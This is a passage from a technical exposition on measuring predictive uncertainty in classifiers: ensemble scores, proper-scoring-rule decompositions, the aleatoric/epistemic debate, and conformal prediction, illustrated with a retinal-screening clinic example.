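$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is 0 if $p$ and $q$ are the same and grows as they differ. The average over all pairs is

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(i)}\,\|\,p^{(j)}\big).$$

*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) proposes this score to avoid mutual information's assumption that the averaged prediction matches the true probabilities. The score is never smaller than mutual information.

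The average pairwise divergence has no upper limit, which is a weakness. Suppose one network gives the second of two classes a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.001. The mutual information is 0.114 and the average pairwise divergence is 0.45. If the second network's probability falls to one in a billion, the mutual information rises only to 0.117, but the pairwise divergence rises to 1.49. This change would not matter to a clinic, since both networks still favour the first class and one is still almost certain of it.

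Gillis and Trappenberg describe a more stable alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays bounded because it compares each of two predictions with their midpoint. With just two networks, its average over all pairs is half the mutual information, so the two scores produce the same ranking. With more networks, the rankings can differ.

### One construction behind many of the scores

Several of these formulas come from a single recipe, which starts from a loss. A loss $\ell(q,y)$ is the penalty for predicting the vector $q$ when the right answer turns out to be $y$. If the true probabilities for an image are $p$, the expected loss is

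$$L(q,p)=\sum_k p_k\,\ell(q,k).$$

The loss is a proper scoring rule if no prediction $q$ has a lower expected loss than the true distribution $p$, so that $L(p,p)\le L(q,p)$ for every $q$. It is strictly proper if every other prediction does worse. Some natural-looking losses are not proper. For example, if the penalty is one minus the probability given to the right answer, a forecaster who believes that a disease is 60% likely gets the lowest expected penalty by claiming 100%.

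For a proper scoring rule, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$L(q,p) = L(p,p) + \big[L(q,p)-L(p,p)\big].$$

The first part would remain even if the model predicted the true probabilities, so it corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The part in brackets is the excess loss from predicting $q$ instead of $p$, which better knowledge could remove. This theory predates its use for neural networks. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) shows that, for two classes, the excess loss is a Bregman divergence, which is the height of a convex curve above one of its tangents. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) separates out the uncertainty in the first part that a clearer statement of the task would remove.

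Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real image, so the split is not yet a usable measure. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) and, independently, Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, solve this by letting the ensemble stand in for the truth. The model answers with the average $\bar p$, each member's prediction counts as one possible truth, and the losses are averaged over the members:

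$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m L\big(\bar p,p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m L\big(p^{(m)},p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic}.$$

The epistemic part is the expected reduction in loss from learning which member was right. The total simplifies to $L(\bar p,\bar p)$ because the expected loss is linear in the true probabilities, so averaging it over the possible truths gives the same result as using their average. A developer therefore needs only one function, $L(p,p)$, which is the expected loss when the predicted probabilities $p$ are the true ones. The total is this function applied to the average prediction, and the aleatoric part is the function's average over the members.

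Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that, for strictly proper losses, the epistemic part is zero only if all the predictions are identical, and it never falls when they spread out further around the same average. Critics dispute whether the two parts should be called aleatoric and epistemic, but that dispute doesn't affect the arithmetic.

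### Log loss, Brier loss and zero-one loss

Most of the scores in use come from three losses. In the table below, $\hat y$ is the grade with the highest averaged probability, and "average" means the average over the members.

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $H(\bar p)$ | average of $H(p^{(m)})$ | mutual information |
| Brier | $1-\sum_k \bar p_k^2$ | average of $1-\sum_k (p_k^{(m)})^2$ | sum of the variances, $V$ |
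| Zero-one | $1-\max_k \bar p_k$ | average of $1-\max_k p_k^{(m)}$ | average of $\max_k p_k^{(m)}-p_{\hat y}^{(m)}$ |

The log loss is $-\log q_y$, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. If outcomes follow the predicted probabilities, its expected value is the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$. The recipe therefore gives predictive entropy, average entropy and mutual information. The excess loss is a KL divergence, so mutual information is also the average KL divergence from the members to their mean. Log loss has no upper limit for confident mistakes. With two classes, the loss for a wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence is about ten times the loss for one given with 50%.

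The Brier loss is the squared distance between the predicted vector and a vector with 1 for the right answer and 0 elsewhere. Its expected value is

$$L(q,p)=\sum_k q_k^2-2\sum_k p_kq_k+1,$$

which becomes $1-\sum_k p_k^2$ when $q$ equals $p$. This is the Gini impurity, the chance of error for someone who guesses a grade at random according to the probabilities $p$. Subtracting it from $L(q,p)$ leaves $\sum_k(q_k-p_k)^2$, and averaging that over the members gives the variance score $V$. The variance that looked ad hoc thus has the same standing as mutual information. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as an estimate of how much squared-error loss better knowledge would save, just as mutual information estimates the saving in log loss.

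The zero-one loss is 1 if the model's top grade is wrong and 0 if it is right. Total uncertainty is one minus the highest probability in the members' averaged prediction. The epistemic part is the expected drop in the error rate if the developer learned which member was right. Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper, because every prediction that ranks the right grade first does equally well. As Hofman and colleagues explain, the epistemic part is therefore zero whenever all the members rank the same grade first, even if one gives it 51% and another 99%.

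Scores from the three losses have different units. Zero-one scores are error rates, while log-loss scores are differences in average log probability. A mutual information of 0.4 is therefore not comparable to a zero-one score of 0.4, and a threshold chosen for one does not apply to the other.

### Three images and two networks

Suppose an ensemble of two networks classifies eyes as needing no referral or needing one. Each pair of numbers gives the probabilities in that order.

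| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.99, 0.01) |
| Second network | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.60, 0.40) |
| Average | (0.500, 0.500) | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.795, 0.205) |
| Total entropy | 0.693 | 0.692 | 0.507 |
| One minus the top averaged probability | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.205 |
| Average entropy | 0.693 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.430 | 0.143 |
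| Sum of the variances | 0 | 0.361 | 0.076 |
| Average pairwise KL divergence | 0 | 1.093 | 0.408 |
| Zero-one epistemic part | 0 | 0.400 | 0 |

If a doctor has time for only one image, ranking by total entropy would give them image A, whose score is higher by only 0.001. One minus the top probability gives the same order, as it always does with two classes. The argument for this order is that a wrong answer harms the patient equally whatever its cause, and the model's answer on image A is no better than a coin toss.

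Ranking by mutual information would send the doctor image B, where at least one of the networks must be badly wrong. The case for this ranking depends on what the doctor can add. If image A shows a truly borderline eye, the doctor may do no better than the model from the same photograph. On image B, the networks have learned conflicting rules, and someone who knows the right rule can tell which network is correct. But each network's low entropy on image B is weak evidence that the image is clear, since a network can be confident and wrong.

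If the doctor has time for only two images, total entropy selects A and B, while mutual information, variance and pairwise divergence all select B and C. Average entropy, which some toolkits offer as a separate score, selects A and C. Each possible pair is therefore selected by at least one common formula.

The zero-one epistemic part ranks B first and leaves A and C tied at zero. For image B, the averaged prediction is no referral. That is the best answer if the first network is right, but if the second is right, it is correct only 10% of the time, and switching would raise that to 90%. The average gain is half of 0.8, or 0.4. For image C, both networks predict no referral, so learning which is right would not change the answer. A clinic that counts wrong labels therefore has no reason to spend a doctor's time on that disagreement. Yet the networks put the chance that this patient needs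 a referral at 1% and 40%, and few clinicians would treat them alike.

### When errors have different costs

Zero-one loss does not reflect the problem with image C because it treats a missed referral and a needless one as equally bad. The recipe also works with a loss that weights them differently. Suppose the model either sends each patient home or refers them to a specialist. Sending home someone who needs a referral carries a penalty of 10, and a needless appointment carries a penalty of 1. The model picks the option with the lower expected penalty according to its prediction, and the loss is the penalty that results. This loss is proper because a model that predicts the true probabilities picks the best option.

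If the chance of needing a referral is $r$, the lowest expected cost is the smaller of $10r$ and $1-r$. The specialist is the better choice as soon as $r$ exceeds one in eleven. All three averages lie above that point, so the model sends all three patients to the specialist. The scores become:

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected cost | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.795 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.350 |
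| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.225 | 0.445 |

Image C now ranks first on both the total and the epistemic part. The appointment would probably be unnecessary, and the networks disagree about whether to make it, because the patient should go home if the probability is 1% but not if it is 40%. The same loss also resolves the earlier comparison over five grades, if grades 2 to 4 need a referral. The image split evenly between grades 0 and 1 scores 0, since either grade means going home. The image with 0.6 on grade 0 and 0.1 on each of the others scores 0.7.

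Hofman and colleagues give a formal reason to match the loss to the use. If a clinic judges the system by its average loss on the images that the model answers, the best order for handing images over is by expected loss, measured with that same loss. This result applies to the true expected loss. The total score only estimates it from the ensemble, and choosing the loss well doesn't correct wrong probabilities. The clinic also has to state openly how heavily it weights each kind of error, because the weights change the order. At 2 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, image C would drop to last place on the total score and to second place, behind image B, on the epistemic part.

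### What stands in for the truth

Even with the loss fixed, the unknown truth can be represented in more than one way. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) sorts the entropy-type scores by which prediction the system uses and what represents the truth. The prediction can come from a single chosen network, the average, or a network drawn at random. The truth can be represented by one reference network, the average, or every network in turn. The combinations give nine measures. If the average fills both roles, the epistemic part is always zero. Only measures that use the average as the truth are guaranteed to stay finite.

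These choices matter when a clinic trains an ensemble but runs a single network to save computing time. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) shows that, for any proper scoring rule, the epistemic part then includes an extra term for the gap between that network's prediction and the ensemble's average prediction. If the clinic runs only the first network on image B, the expected log loss is 1.450, made up of 0.262 for the aleatoric part, 0.430 for mutual information and 0.758 for the gap. Reporting mutual information alone would leave out most of the epistemic part.

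The pairwise score equals the mutual information plus the average gap. If the clinic ran the second network instead, the gap would be 0.567, so a network picked at random has an average gap of 0.663. Adding the mutual information of 0.430 gives 1.093, the average pairwise divergence in the table. Kotelevskii and Panov prove this identity for all strictly proper losses. Mutual information therefore suits a system that answers with the average, while pairwise divergence suits one that answers with a randomly chosen network. The identity also reduces the computation needed for the pairwise score, because each network has to be compared only with the average rather than with every other network.

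None of these estimates is safe to use in general. Kotelevskii and Panov show that none is guaranteed to lie above or below the true excess loss, and that the best one for a given input depends on whether the ensemble overestimates or underestimates the total for that input, which nobody can know in advance. Suppose both networks return (0.99, 0.01) for an image from a new camera, but the patient needs a referral. The entropy is 0.06, and mutual information, variance and pairwise divergence are all 0.

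## Whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be measured separately

Engineers want to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty because the two need different remedies. If a retinal photograph is blurred, or the eye falls between two grades, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more training photographs of the same kind will not help. The clinic needs a better camera, another test or a doctor's judgement. If the photograph is sharp but comes from a camera missing from the training data, the uncertainty is epistemic, and the developer can collect images from that camera or the clinic can stop using the model with it. A developer who mistakes epistemic uncertainty for aleatoric stops collecting data too early, while the opposite mistake means paying for photographs that don't improve the model.

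Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to risk analysis and reliability engineering, where engineers already knew that the boundary depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* gives the example of a die roll, which is random in a model that ignores the die's exact motion but predictable in principle in one that tracks it. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly notes that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible with the original inputs. For example, a scan that shows the retina in depth might settle a case that a flat photograph leaves open.

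### The argument for the entropy split

The usual way to separate the two is the entropy decomposition, which divides the entropy of the averaged prediction into the average entropy of the single predictions and the mutual information. Hofman and colleagues still use it for the ensembles in their November 2026 benchmark. The argument for it has five steps:

1. The entropy of the averaged prediction measures how uncertain the model is about the label.
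2. If the model knew the true probabilities for a photograph, only the randomness of the label would remain, and the entropy of those probabilities measures it.
3. The model does not know them, but the ensemble's members are plausible candidates, so the average of their entropies estimates that randomness.
4. What is left over is the mutual information, the expected fall in entropy from learning which candidate is right.
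5. More training data would reveal which candidate is right, so mutual information measures what more data would remove.

The arithmetic follows from the definition of entropy, and nobody disputes it. Critics dispute the third and fifth steps, and question whether the resulting numbers have the properties that measures of noise and ignorance should have.

### Testing the split against properties a measure should have

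*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a sound uncertainty measure should satisfy. Epistemic uncertainty should be zero when the model assigns all its probability to one candidate probability vector, and highest when it spreads that probability evenly over all possible vectors. It should not change if all the candidates shift by the same amount. Mutual information satisfies only the first of these three properties.

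Suppose a model estimates the chance that an eye needs a referral. With no information, it might assign equal probability to every chance from 0% to 100%. Its total uncertainty is then 1.00 bit, the same as a fair coin toss, of which 0.72 is aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. A second model has learned that eyes of this kind either all need a referral or none do, and it assigns the two cases equal probability. Its total uncertainty is also 1.00 bit, but all of it is epistemic. The second model has more information than the first, yet its epistemic score is more than three times as high.

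Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between candidates more than it measures ignorance. They accept that the numbers are correct as information theory. If the eyes are all alike, learning the truth would remove all the uncertainty. If any chance is possible, the truth probably lies somewhere in the middle, and most of the uncertainty would remain. The dispute is about what "epistemic" should mean. Mutual information suits a developer deciding whether to buy data, who needs the expected gain from knowing more. It suits a clinic less well, because deciding whether a photograph is within the model's competence requires a measure of the model's ignorance.

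The property about moving candidates is more disputed. Mutual information is 0.04 bits when the candidates are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, but 0.07 bits when they are spread evenly between 60% and 100%. Wimmer and colleagues count this as a fault, but Toure and Stephens want a measure that is more sensitive when the average probability is close to zero.

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any training, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If they share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even for eyes that are truly ambiguous. Early in training, the difference is therefore at best a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty.

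They trained deep ensembles and Laplace approximations on growing shares of two standard image collections, from 1% to 100% of the data. The noise in the images does not depend on how many are used, so under an additive split the aleatoric estimate should have risen towards a constant. In three of the four cases, it started high and fell. A developer with few images, as is common in medicine, could read that high estimate as a sign that more data would be useless, just when it would help most.

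The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depended on the method. When Wimmer and colleagues trained models on images of rectangles and then showed them random polygons, the Laplace approximation attributed almost all of the extra uncertainty to the epistemic part, while both parts rose with the ensemble.

### Several quantities under each name

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use both "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to the randomness in the training labels, the randomness in the test labels, the entropy the model's prediction would still have after unlimited data, or the average entropy of the current candidate models' predictions. If one hurried grader labelled the training photographs and a panel of specialists labelled the test set, the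 two sets of labels would contain different amounts of randomness, and the average entropy from an ensemble trained on little data may match neither.

"Epistemic" also has several meanings. It can refer to how much the prediction's entropy would fall with unlimited data, to uncertainty about the model's weights, or to mutual information. Uncertainty about the weights can stay high after the predictions have settled, because many different sets of weights give the same predictions.

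Mutual information can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. For the model with no information about referrals, it is 0.28 bits whatever the true chance of referral is. If that chance is 50%, unlimited data will remove none of the model's 1.00 bit of uncertainty. If it is 90%, data will remove 0.53 bits, and if it is 100%, data will remove the full 1.00 bit. The 0.28 bits is an average over all the chances of referral that are possible under the model, so it can be far from the amount data would remove in a particular case.

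Bickford Smith and colleagues confirmed this with models simple enough for exact calculation. The estimation error came from having little data and went away as observations increased. They also point to earlier small-data experiments, including those of Wimmer and colleagues, in which assuming that all the entropy would eventually disappear would have been more accurate than using mutual information.

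Even so, mutual information works well for choosing which images to label next, and it beat predictive entropy in the experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues report. Their explanation is that it roughly tracks how much information the next label will provide about the model's weights, and a developer choosing the next few images needs only this short-run quantity. Success at this task is therefore no evidence that mutual information measures total removable uncertainty.

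### Reducible by which data?

The fifth step of the argument has a deeper problem, because "more data" can mean more data from the same source or data from a different one. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty and its usual measure can contradict each other. Young's example is abstract, but it can be adapted to a clinic. Suppose every training photograph comes from an old camera. Images from a new camera sometimes show a mark that either always means disease or never does, and the old camera's photographs contain no information about which.

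For a marked image, the model's uncertainty is one bit, all of it mutual information. A million more photographs from the old camera would leave it at one bit, but a single labelled image with the mark would reduce it to zero. This uncertainty is epistemic under the formula, but not under the definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that disappears with more training data. Young proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that only a different source can remove. To address the second part, a developer has to change the data collection or narrow the model's operating domain.

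Disagreement among the members of an ensemble may not reflect epistemic uncertainty. Young analyses two extremes of training. In one, the members converge on the same prediction even though the true epistemic uncertainty has not changed. In the other, their disagreement is left over from the random starting weights, and its size depends on a setting the developer chose. Ordinary deep ensembles are closer to the second extreme.

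### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest replacing the two-way split with quantities derived from a decision. The developer specifies the possible actions $a$ and a loss $\ell(a,z)$, which is the cost of action $a$ when the unknown quantity turns out to be $z$. The uncertainty in the model's beliefs $p$ is the lowest loss it can expect to achieve:

$$h(p)=\min_a \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\big[\ell(a,z)\big].$$

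Familiar measures follow from this. Suppose the model has to predict the pressure in a patient's eye, and the loss is the squared error. For any prediction $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-z)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(z)+\big(a-\mathbb{E}[z]\big)^2,$$

so the best prediction is the mean, and the loss that remains is the variance. If the model instead reports probabilities, $h(p)$ is the function $L(p,p)$ from the earlier recipe for proper scoring rules, so log loss gives the entropy. Two clinics that make different decisions may therefore need different measures, and neither choice is arbitrary.

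The removable part is the expected fall in this quantity after $m$ new observations:

$$h(p_n)-\mathbb{E}\big[h(p_{n+m})\big].$$

To calculate the expected fall, the developer must state the loss, the training procedure and the data collection plan. Stating the plan resolves the contradiction in Young's example. The expected fall is zero if the developer plans to collect more photographs from the old camera, and the whole bit if the plan is to label one marked image from the new camera.

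This framework is clearer than the old one but not easier to compute. The developer does not have the future data, so the model has to simulate it, and a model trained on little data from a new camera will simulate that camera's images badly. Bickford Smith and colleagues expect the error to grow with the amount of simulated data, and recommend estimating the effect of a limited batch of data rather than an infinite one. They also warn that a model's uncertainty cannot by itself show whether to trust the model, since that requires comparison with outside data.

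### How closely the two estimates move together

Even a theoretically flawed split could be useful if its two numbers responded to different problems. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this by implementing nineteen uncertainty methods and evaluating them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the much smaller CIFAR-10. One method ran only on CIFAR-10 because of memory and stability problems. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over probability vectors, so the entropy decomposition applies to them.

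On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Another family of decompositions, based on Bregman divergences, gave similar results.

Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data and the model knows less about them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues used disagreement between human annotators as a stand-in for true aleatoric uncertainty. Its rank correlation with the models' epistemic estimates was at most 0.45. This figure is rough, since errors in the epistemic estimates would tend to lower it, but it is far below 0.78.

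Mucsányi and colleagues also found two separate estimators with a rank correlation of only 0.15. One was the ordinary output of a single network. The other was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis method was the best of all at detecting corrupted images and had no correlation with annotator disagreement. However, they had tuned it on the same type and severity of corruption as the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. The low correlation shows that two scores can carry different information, but not that both are accurate.

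If two uncertainty scores rise and fall together, a clinic cannot treat them as two separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the clinic uses each score to flag the top tenth of its photographs. If the scores were unrelated, the second would also flag about 10% of the photographs flagged by the first. With bell-shaped scores and a rank correlation of 0.9, the overlap would be roughly 70%. A photograph flagged by both scores is not necessarily both noisy and unfamiliar, because one problem could have raised both. Separate scores are most useful when one is high and the other low, but a strong correlation makes such photographs rare.

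A clinic that only wants to hand over the photographs most likely to cause errors does not need to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The best order is by expected loss, which is the sum of the two. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the epistemic part should get extra weight only if the clinic also wants to limit the loss that a perfect model would not incur.

### When the true parts are correlated too

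High correlation between the two estimates does not prove that a decomposition has failed. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties may themselves be strongly correlated, for instance if a model errs mostly on ambiguous images. To check this, researchers need data for which they know both.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, co-authored by Mucsányi, provides data with known uncertainty for numerical predictions. It keeps the inputs of 13 real datasets but generates the outcomes from chosen functions and noise, so the uncertainty a learner should have after seeing the training sample can be calculated. When epistemic uncertainty is defined as the spread of the functions still plausible after training, the true epistemic and aleatoric parts had an average rank correlation of 0.42.

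The table shows results for four of the 17 methods. The last two columns show how much the correlation between a method's estimates exceeded the true correlation, under two definitions of epistemic uncertainty.

| Method | Correlation between the two estimates | Excess, counting only the spread of plausible functions | Excess, also counting the model's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
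| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| NGBoost-NIG (decision trees) | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

Most methods were close to the true correlation under the narrower definition, and the study concludes that the problem is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues reported. But the study covers only numerical predictions from tabular data, so it does not overturn the ImageNet results.

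The study also shows that a low correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates does not show that they are accurate, since two independent random numbers would also be uncorrelated. Across all the methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The methods with the least excess correlation were not the most accurate.

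Another approach is to train the two estimates separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own parameters and trains the epistemic estimate on prediction error and the aleatoric estimate on persistent ambiguity in the labels. This greatly reduced the correlation between the estimates on five benchmarks without harming predictions. To train the aleatoric estimate for retinal photographs, a developer would need a record of that ambiguity, such as grades from several specialists for each image. Mucsányi and colleagues found few large datasets of any kind with multiple labels per image.

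### Two proposals from 2026

Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026) propose a new foundation for the measures in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*. They score uncertainty by the size of a distribution's highest density region, which is the smallest set of values that contains a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%.

Suppose one model predicts that a measurement is equally likely to lie between 9 and 11 or between 49 and 51, and another spreads its prediction evenly from 10 to 50. The first prediction has a variance of about 400 and the second 133, so the first is more uncertain by variance. Their highest density regions have sizes of 4 and 40, which gives the opposite order. That order makes sense if the user wants the most likely value, because variance measures spread around the mean, and the mean of the first prediction is 30, which has zero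 probability. Entropy gives the same order as region size here, but Goring and colleagues object that it can be negative for continuous quantities and that it is sensitive to very unlikely values.

They prove that their aleatoric and epistemic measures satisfy an adapted version of Wimmer and colleagues' properties. Their measure of total uncertainty violates one of these properties because it can fall when the model's beliefs spread out. They argue that this is acceptable because an overconfident model may move closer to the truth as it becomes less sure. In tests on three kinds of artificial data, the version that averages over all shares of probability ranked predictions better than variance and entropy did.

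The proposal is still far from clinical use. Its aleatoric measure is defined by the true distribution, which was supplied in the main experiments but would not be available in a hospital. The theory covers continuous quantities, not a choice between five grades, and the regions can take a lot of computation when there are many dimensions. The epistemic measure is the size of a region of model parameters, so it is open to Bickford Smith and colleagues' objection that uncertainty about parameters need not match uncertainty about predictions.

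*Subjective Risk Decomposition* keeps the existing formulas and explains where they come from. It treats the true probabilities as a forecast and scores them against outcomes drawn from the model's own predictions. For a strictly proper loss, the expected score has three parts:

$$\text{expected subjective risk}=\text{bias}+\text{epistemic}+\text{aleatoric}.$$

The earlier recipe gives the last two parts for the same loss. On this account, entropy-based and variance-based measures disagree because they assume different losses, so choosing between them doesn't require a list of properties.

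Under this approach, the same disagreement can also count as epistemic or aleatoric depending on how the clinic uses the networks, even if the networks, the photograph and the total risk stay the same. For image B in the earlier example, two networks gave opposite answers, with an average entropy of 0.262 and a mutual information of 0.430. If the clinic will run one of them but has not decided which, the 0.430 is epistemic. If it always runs both and averages their predictions, there is no choice left to make, and the whole 0.692 is the entropy of a single predictor, which researchers would usually call aleatoric.

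The approach leads back to the standard formulas, so it does not reduce the correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues measured. Its main practical contribution is the bias term, which the usual sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty leaves out. In the earlier example of two networks that both put the chance of referral at 1%, the aleatoric part was close to zero and the epistemic part was zero. If the true chance is 90%, the bias under log loss is 2.22, but the clinic cannot calculate this because it does not know the true chance.

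## Prediction sets and intervals with guaranteed coverage

A clinic can count how often a model was wrong on photographs that specialists have already graded, though it cannot know the true chance that a particular eye needs a referral. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s, turns such a count into a guarantee. The software returns a prediction set, such as "grade 2 or 3", instead of a single grade. The developer chooses in advance how often the set must contain the true grade, a share called coverage.

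### Split conformal prediction step by step

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. It needs a trained model and a calibration set of labelled photographs that the model did not see in training. Suppose the developer has 999 of these photographs and allows the prediction sets to miss the true grade 10% of the time.

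1. For each calibration photograph, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true grade from one. This is the conformal score, and it is high when the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 999 scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th as the cut-off.
3. For a new photograph, calculate the score that each grade would get if it were the true one. Output every grade whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

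If the 900th score is 0.85, a grade enters the set when its probability is at least 0.15. For the probabilities (0.02, 0.08, 0.60, 0.25, 0.05), the set is grades 2 and 3. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and an error allowance of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the set has to include every grade. With a 10% allowance, this happens when there are fewer than nine calibration cases.

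For a numerical prediction, such as the pressure in an eye, the simplest score is the distance between the predicted and true values. The output interval runs from the prediction minus the cut-off to the prediction plus the cut-off. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that these intervals have the same width for every input. They add that dividing the error by an estimate of its usual size makes the intervals wider where the noise is greater.

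An interval can have the right coverage and still be too wide to be useful. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a model that predicts where a vehicle will be in six seconds by assuming constant speed and direction. A tenth of its errors exceed 23.8 metres, so a circular region with 90% coverage has a radius of about 24 metres, which is far too large for planning a path through traffic.

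### The guarantee and its proof

If $C(X)$ is the set for a new input $X$ and $Y$ is its true label, the guarantee is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. The only assumption about the data is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Photographs drawn at random from one archive are exchangeable, but they generally aren't if the calibration photographs come from one hospital and the new one from another.

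*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the standard proof, which uses only ranks. The proof adds the new photograph's score for its true grade to the 999 calibration scores. Because every order is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The prediction set contains the true grade exactly when this score is at or below the cut-off, which means its rank is 900 or lower. The probability of that is 900/1,000, so coverage is 90%, and ties can only raise it.

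The proof does not depend on how good the model is. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even random scores would give valid sets, but the sets would contain a random selection of labels.

### Averages over calibration sets and patients

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. *A Unified Perspective* drew 1,000 calibration images from ImageNet, measured coverage on the other 49,000, and repeated this 1,000 times. Average coverage was 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the calibration sets gave coverage of at least 90%. A clinic has one calibration set, so its chance of reaching the target is only slightly better than even. With 999 calibration cases, coverage lies between about 88% and 92% for 95% of calibration sets, so the shortfall is usually small. In the ImageNet experiment, a stricter cut-off raised the share of calibration sets that reached the target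 to 90.4% and increased the average prediction set from 1.8 labels to 2.0.

Average coverage can hide much lower coverage for some patients. If 90% of patients get 95% coverage and the other 10% get 45%, overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

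Prediction sets are especially likely to miss rare outcomes. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths in intensive care from patients' first-day records, using data from 82 hospitals. One model, calibrated separately for patients with and without a particular measurement, had an overall coverage of 89.5%, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had a prediction set that included death. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the sets could miss most deaths and still come close to the 90% target.

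Coverage among patients who died also depended on the scale of the predicted probabilities. When You and colleagues multiplied the predicted odds of death by four and recalibrated, the sets included death for 59.3% of the patients who died, compared with 2.4% when they divided the odds by four. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, and AUROC did not change because the patients' ranking stayed the same. A hospital that checked only overall coverage and AUROC could not have distinguished the original model from the two rescaled ones.

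### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every patient

Earlier theorems restated by Barber and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, we cannot solve this problem by requiring 90% coverage at every single input, which statisticians call conditional coverage. If the inputs include continuous measurements, such as blood pressure to any number of decimals, no calibration patient matches the new one exactly, so we cannot rule out from the data that outcomes change abruptly at that point. A method that guarantees coverage there for every possible distribution must return intervals of infinite expected length at almost every such input. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for intervals around the conditional mean or median.

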